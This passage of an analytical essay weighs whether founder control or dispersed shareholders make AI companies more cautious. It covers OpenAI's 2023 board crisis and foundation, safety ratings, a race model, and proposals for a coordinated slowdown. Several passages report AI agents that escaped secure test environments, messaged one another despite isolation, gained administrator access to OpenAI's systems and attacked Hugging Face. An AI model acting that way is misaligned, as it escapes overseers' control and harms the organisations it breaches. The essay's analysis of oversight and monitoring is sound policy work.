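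Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, has asked the SEC to withdraw the plan. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) offers talking points for persuading Congress to oppose it. Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

These changes make stewardship harder, but they do not fully explain the index funds' record. Vanguard and State Street also supported none of the AI proposals in the 2024 season, before the lawsuit and the SEC's new guidance.

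### Who pays for stewardship

Even without political pressure, fund managers would have a financial reason to do too little. A manager that persuades an AI company to be more careful pays for the work but shares the benefit with every other investor. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and prevents $1 billion of expected losses across the stock market. A manager whose index funds own 5% of the market saves its clients $50 million, so the clients would want to pay for the campaign. But the manager earns only a fee, perhaps 0.05% of assets a year. On $50 million that is $25,000 a year, so after ten years the manager would have recovered an eighth of what it spent. A competitor's index fund that owned the same shares would gain just as much for its clients without paying for the campaign, so it could charge a lower fee.

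NBIM has a stronger incentive, because it invests for a single owner, the Norwegian state, and does not compete with other managers for customers. It holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so the same campaign would be worth $15 million to its owner. This may be one reason it has said and done more about AI in public than American managers several times its size.

A coalition can spread the cost. If 20 investors each paid $100,000, the index manager in the example would recover its share in four years. But each member would do better by leaving and letting the other 19 pay, and the coalition cannot stop investors who never joined from benefiting.

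A controlling founder avoids this problem, because a founder who orders more safety testing can make every shareholder pay part of the cost.

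## AI companies without a founder in command

A controlling founder can make all shareholders bear the cost of caution, but so can anyone else who chooses the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses them. At Alphabet, two founders choose them, but a hired executive runs the company. At Microsoft and Amazon, no single shareholder can decide a vote alone. These four companies are the closest available comparison for Meta and SpaceX.

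### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it, but he has never had the votes to choose its directors. In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six people, including Altman, controlled the company, and investors had no say in who sat on the board. On 17 November four of the directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that the decision had no single cause, according to Newsday.

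The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Many of them also expected to make money from a planned share sale, which the crisis put in doubt. If the directors had held out, the company might have lost nearly all its staff. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

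The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The crisis is a poor test of whether investors tolerate caution, since the directors were not trying to hold back a model. But their loss of trust in Altman is hard to separate from safety. Toner said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and directors cannot oversee safety without reliable information. The crisis also showed that a chief executive without a voting majority can be almost impossible to remove if the staff and the main investor are ready to leave too. Taking away a founder's extra votes would therefore not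 necessarily make the founder answer to a board.

### What the foundation can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of stock, Class N, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's voteless shares of the same name. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose the change, sets out the foundation's main powers:

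- The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
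- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the safety information that it receives.

Neither Meta's directors nor Anthropic's trustees have such an explicit right to stop a release. The foundation would still control the board if it sold its entire 26% stake in OpenAI, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

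For now, that stake gives the foundation a financial interest in OpenAI's success, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't have. If a delay cut the company's value by $5 billion, the foundation would have $1.3 billion less to spend on charity.

The committee has already used its authority. Kolter testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. Even so, these delays are the clearest known case of directors delaying a model at a leading AI company.

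The people who hold these powers are less independent than the rules suggest. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff to help oversee the company.

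The committee has to learn about a danger before it can act. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's employees saw several signs of trouble. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this.

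### A pause without a founder's votes

OpenAI realized that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. It then slowed its own research, as it describes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

1. It stopped frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume as it added protections.
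2. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.
3. It held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.
4. It expanded its monitoring of models in training, at a cost of roughly a fifth of the computing power that the monitored work uses.

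OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "critical" level defined in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed the release of one of its own models over such concerns.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Its two-week pause was short, but it interrupted training, whereas Meta kept developing the underlying models when it delayed its Muse agent. OpenAI paused while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company has good reason to show investors uninterrupted progress. It had filed confidential listing papers in June, as Fortune (2026) reported.

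OpenAI's chief executive has no voting majority, and the company still accepted a setback for the sake of caution. Some of this caution was unavoidable, because the agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, which the company would have had to secure anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause. There is no public evidence that the foundation ordered the pause.

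The pause is also weak evidence about dispersed investors, because the foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and investors who disliked the pause could not have replaced them. It is evidence that a company can be cautious without a controlling founder, but not that it can be cautious without any protection against its shareholders.

OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff is less reassuring. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is their side of a dispute. Still, they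 could appeal to a committee with the power to halt a release.

### Alphabet's founders and their hired chief executive

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remain directors. Together they can keep Sundar Pichai as chief executive even if every outside investor objects, and they could also have him removed.

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it widely, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. That decision helped OpenAI take the lead with ChatGPT in late 2022. Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. When an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The founders' votes protected Pichai from shareholders throughout, but Google still gave up its caution once a competitor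 released a chatbot.

Brin has since pushed for more speed. In a memo that The New York Times reported in February 2025, he told employees working on Google's Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Neither founder is known to have made Pichai delay a model for safety. Their power over him makes Google more careful only if they want more caution than he does.

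### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon come closest to the dispersed ownership that critics of founder control prefer. Both have published rules for handling dangerous models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes them in its list of twelve developers. Dispersed ownership has therefore not prevented them from making the same kind of written commitments as their competitors.

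Executives at AI companies without a founder in command have also raced their competitors. When Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for one, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft was more careful the next year, when it postponed Recall.

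Microsoft and Amazon aren't good tests of how dispersed investors react when a company withholds one of the world's most powerful models. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's, so those developers have made many of the hardest decisions for them.

### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling extremely capable AI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but seven outside experts, most of them academics, assign the grades. The institute then averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The experts used evidence available by 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach or OpenAI's pause.

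SaferAI, a research non-profit, scores how well companies identify and reduce AI risks. The percentages in the table date from 2025, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assesses companies' safety policies, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

| Company | Who chose most of the directors in June 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
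|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An independent trust, once it filled its seats | C+ (2.66) | 35% |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Two founders, with a hired chief executive | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | One founder, who is chief executive | D+ (1.32) | 22% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | One founder, who is chief executive | F (0.65) | 18% |
| Microsoft | Dispersed investors | Not graded | – |
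| Amazon | Dispersed investors | Not graded | – |

The other four companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.88 and 0.33. They are hard to compare with American companies, partly because the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulations.

A third rating measures how models behave when they act as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst. Such a rating may reflect a company's decision to release its weights more than who controls the company.

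### How much the grades can prove

The two companies run by a single controlling founder have the lowest grades in the table. They average 0.99 on the index, compared with 2.32 for the other three. But with only five graded companies, two chosen at random would be the bottom two one time in ten.

The result also depends on how one classifies Anthropic. Its founders now hold a voting majority, and counting it as founder-controlled would put such companies at both the top and the bottom of the table. But the founders did not have that majority when the panel graded the company, so it cannot explain the C+. If Anthropic and Alphabet both count as founder-controlled, the founder-controlled average rises from 0.99 to 1.66, and OpenAI is the only graded company left for comparison.

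The index includes companies mainly for how capable their models are, and it does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. It therefore lacks the comparison that matters most for this dispute, and a low grade for Meta cannot show that Meta would be safer if dispersed investors controlled it.

The index is also slightly circular as evidence on this question, because companies score higher on one indicator if their legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This favours Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the ranking. A rough recalculation from the letter grades, without the entire governance area, leaves the five companies in the same order.

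Other differences between the companies are harder to adjust for. Anthropic's founders created its trust because they were already worried about AI, so the same worry may explain both its structure and its grade. Meta and xAI are tied to social networks, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to want reliable models. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, and xAI was the only one of the five that did not answer the index's survey.

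A company's grade can change while the same person remains in control. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Zuckerberg, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk. A founder's fear of AI does not reliably predict the grade either, since Musk has warned of catastrophe for years and Zuckerberg has played down the danger.

No company did well on existential safety, the area of the index closest to catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic answers to a trust, OpenAI to a foundation, Google DeepMind to a pair of founders, and Meta to a single founder.

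## Whether protection from shareholders removes the pressure to race

Competition probably explains why companies with such different control structures all weakened their promises to pause unilaterally. Race pressure, the push to develop or release AI faster because others may get there first, has several sources, and a founder's voting control protects a company only from the pressure that comes from shareholders.

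### Where the pressure comes from

| Source | What a company that slows down may face | Do founder votes block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' demands | Votes against directors, then a new chief executive | Yes |
| Rivals' releases | A lost lead | No |
| Need for new capital | Worse terms, or no money at all | No |
| Fixed computing bills | The same payments with less revenue to cover them | No |
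| Staff paid in shares | Departures if the share price falls | No |
| Customers | A switch to somebody's newer model | No |
| Governments | Lost contracts, or demands to stay ahead of other countries | No |
| The founder's wish to be first | Personal disappointment | No, and they remove people who could restrain the founder |

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares, and a lower share price adds to other pressures in the table. Suppose a company pays its staff $10 billion a year in stock and the price falls by 30%. It must then give them 43% more shares to pay the same amount, or lose some of them to a competitor.

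Staying off the stock market doesn't remove the need for money either. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Governments can push for speed as well as caution. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on optimism about AI, so politicians have a reason to fear a slowdown even if they also fear the technology.

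### Bills that a vote cannot postpone

Anthropic's founders can win any general shareholder vote, but the company has promised to pay for years of computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Its customers have promised far less, since they can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

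Controlling founders would outvote a shareholder who wants to end a delay, but an unpaid supplier can sue or cut off the company's computing power without winning a vote. Lenders can often also demand early repayment if a borrower's finances deteriorate. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and Google also sells competing models.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the $800 billion in bills fell due evenly over eight years. Anthropic would owe $25 billion a quarter, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If revenue stopped growing, the company would be about $8 billion short each quarter before paying its employees. Its cash after the listing, roughly $248 billion, would cover that gap for more than seven years. If it also lost half its revenue to competitors with newer models, the cash would last less than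 four years.

A company with these commitments could still accept a delay of six weeks, or even a year, but it would struggle to survive a long period without growth. Suppliers and investors would probably react long before the money ran out. The company can reduce the pressure by using the same computers to serve existing customers or study safety while it stops training a new model. But the founders chose to sign these contracts, and a founder who doesn't have to fear shareholders can more easily sign large ones.

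### A race with no shareholders in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain level of capability and decides how many precautions to take, which slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Every team likes its own safe victory best and a disaster least. In the model, a team's enmity is how much it dislikes a rival's safe victory, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

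Suppose a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and each month of precautions removes a twelfth of that risk, so 12 months removes all of it. Company A is three months ahead of company B, and both know it. Each company values its own safe victory at 100, the other's safe victory at 50, and a disaster at 0.

1. A plans to take all 12 months. B could take eight, finish a month before A and win. Its chance of avoiding disaster would be two thirds, so this is worth 67 to B, compared with 50 if it lets A win. B therefore races.
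2. A expects this and cuts its precautions to nine months. B could now win by taking five, which is worth 42. Letting A win is worth only 37.5, since A has become less safe. B still races.
3. A cuts its precautions to six months. To win, B would have to take less than three, which is worth at most 25. Letting A win is also worth 25, so B gains nothing by cutting further.

A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. Without B, A would have spent the full 12 months on precautions. In general, the time the leader can spend on precautions equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to 12 months.

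| Value to B of A's safe victory | B's enmity | A's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 12 months | 0% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 6 months | 50% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 4 months | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 75% |

This example has no shareholders, and nobody in it fears dismissal. A cuts its precautions because B's leaders distrust it, so even a very careful founder may have to hurry if a competitor distrusts him.

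Founders who fear AI won't necessarily be cautious. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and later started xAI to compete with both. A founder who believes that rivals would misuse a powerful AI will race harder to stop them from winning, perhaps for unselfish reasons. A diversified investor who owns shares in competing AI companies hardly cares which one wins. By this reasoning, diversified investors would be the safest people to put in charge if they used their power, but so far they mostly haven't.

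The leader's advantage shrinks as more companies join the race. If the companies' positions are spread at random over a 12-month range and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 42% with two companies and 67% with five.

Those figures are far too high to be forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. But a less deadly technology would not ease the pressure to race. If skipping every precaution led to disaster only 20% of the time, B would have less to fear from hurrying, A could take only the precautions its three-month lead allowed, and the chance of disaster would be 15%. B's founder would behave the same way if he sincerely put the danger at 20% when it was really much greater.

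The model also assumes that safety only ever slows a company down. Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when the careful company leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. If Anthropic's standards are still too low, speeding up the field to spread them is a bad trade, especially since a company in second place can also set an example.

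### The attempt to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and does not mention shareholders.

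Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. So did Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, whose role includes shared authority to approve Meta's models for release. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

Critics replied that the people building the technology could stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) included this objection, along with the objections that established companies wanted regulation to keep out newcomers and that China would not wait. The objection that builders could stop is stronger against a controlling founder, who could order a halt and keep the job, than against an ordinary engineer, whose resignation would change little.

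On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan for companies and governments. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development since the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

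- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and its promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify it.

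Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time making their models safe, but he did not ask them to stop training models.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Zuckerberg refused, saying that companies could slow down individually. Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to give customers slower progress. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

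At the end of September the same companies, together with Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg said the industry needed to build public confidence that its technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves, and Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg signed it after rejecting an agreement that would have slowed Meta down, and this one let every company continue.

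### What companies have done alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident forced the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considered six weeks a long delay because the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

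Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers, were following (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

These measures go further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. They are also stronger evidence of costly caution than Meta's postponement of Muse, because Anthropic delayed the underlying technology as well as a product. The founders' voting majority may have helped Amodei feel safe when he made the announcement, but it was less than two weeks old, and he had begun moving staff before the listing.

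Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price that morning.

Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company needed three months to produce each model and relied entirely on the previous one for help, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from four models a year to about three and a half, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to two.

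The Straits Times attributes the shorter period partly to investor pressure. But investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and Amodei had just announced a costly delay without apparent damage to the share price. He also calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, which explains some of the gap. Race pressure probably explains much of the rest, because a long wait would let competitors use their newest models while Anthropic could not use its own. Constantin reports that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a large advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

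OpenAI, where no founder has a voting majority, has also slowed down alone. Fortune reported that in September the company paused training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI was responding to an accident, whereas Anthropic acted before one. SpaceX is not known to have taken a comparable step, although Musk endorsed the slowdown and no shareholder could have stopped him from taking one.

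### Whether founders make better partners in an agreement

If companies can escape the race only by agreeing to slow down, controlling founders may be the best people to make the agreement. Musk can commit SpaceX without persuading a sceptical board, and investors cannot replace him for keeping his word. Suppose a slowdown costs each company $20 billion a year in profit. In the second year of the agreement, a hedge fund could buy 2% of a company with dispersed investors, promise the other shareholders to restore the lost profit, and win enough votes to replace several directors. It could not do this at SpaceX or Meta, where the founder controls the vote.

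This is a serious advantage, but September's events did not demonstrate it. Altman answered Amodei as quickly as Musk did, so a fast declaration did not require a voting majority. A majority would matter more once members had to make sacrifices to keep an agreement, and no agreement has reached that stage. A founder's votes also protect an agreement only from investors, so Musk, whose views on a slowdown changed within weeks, could easily join an agreement and just as easily leave it.

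Founders who oppose an agreement have the same protection. If five companies must all join, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five do is 33%. Zuckerberg has already refused, and nobody at Meta can overrule him. If the holdout had dispersed investors, funds that owned shares in all five companies could press it to join, because a slowdown that bound every company would protect the rest of their portfolios without handing the market to a rival. The funds might not try, given how little they have done about AI so far, but at Meta they would lose the vote even if they did.

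The other companies could take extra precautions without Meta if they were far enough ahead. A nine-month lead, for example, would give them up to nine months before Meta caught up. But Meta's models now compete with the best, so the other companies have little time to spare. And since one developer can release what all the others hold back, it would not be enough for most of them to be careful.

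### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have been unwilling to accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court thought it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety.

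Amodei had written that companies would need a government waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers quote both men in their complaint (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Public statements of support are much weaker evidence than a signed contract, and the subscribers may well lose. But the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against a real agreement.

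Founder control is no defence, because the law applies to what the companies agreed, regardless of who held the votes inside them. A founder's ability to act quickly may even be a disadvantage, since the subscribers allege that most of the coordination happened on a single day, when four leaders published their views within hours of each other.

Legislation could solve both this problem and Zuckerberg's refusal, since companies are allowed to obey a law together and a founder cannot opt out of one. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and create powers to pace development as a whole. Such a law would make it matter much less whether a founder or dispersed investors controlled each company. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes seeking safety cooperation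 with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. He does not think either country has to stop.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Members of an agreement would also need to know that the others were keeping it. A company can hide a training run, or thousands of AI agents doing research on its own computers, though it cannot hide a public release. Founders who distrust one another will suspect hidden work even when there is none, and each will then be tempted to cheat first.

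Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would see the training process as well as finished models, and could report a company that broke its promises. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR do this work. But a founder who admits evaluators voluntarily can usually send them away. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, and evaluators would need similar legal protection before Musk could rely on their findings at Meta, or Zuckerberg on their findings at SpaceX.

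Armstrong and colleagues' model gives such evaluators a reason to be careful about what they publish. Teams in the model take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a trailing team that sees it can catch the leader has more reason to cut its precautions. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The public has a strong claim to know this, but competitors also learn from it that they have less time to catch up. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing whether each company had kept to its limits and giving the details of its progress only to the government.
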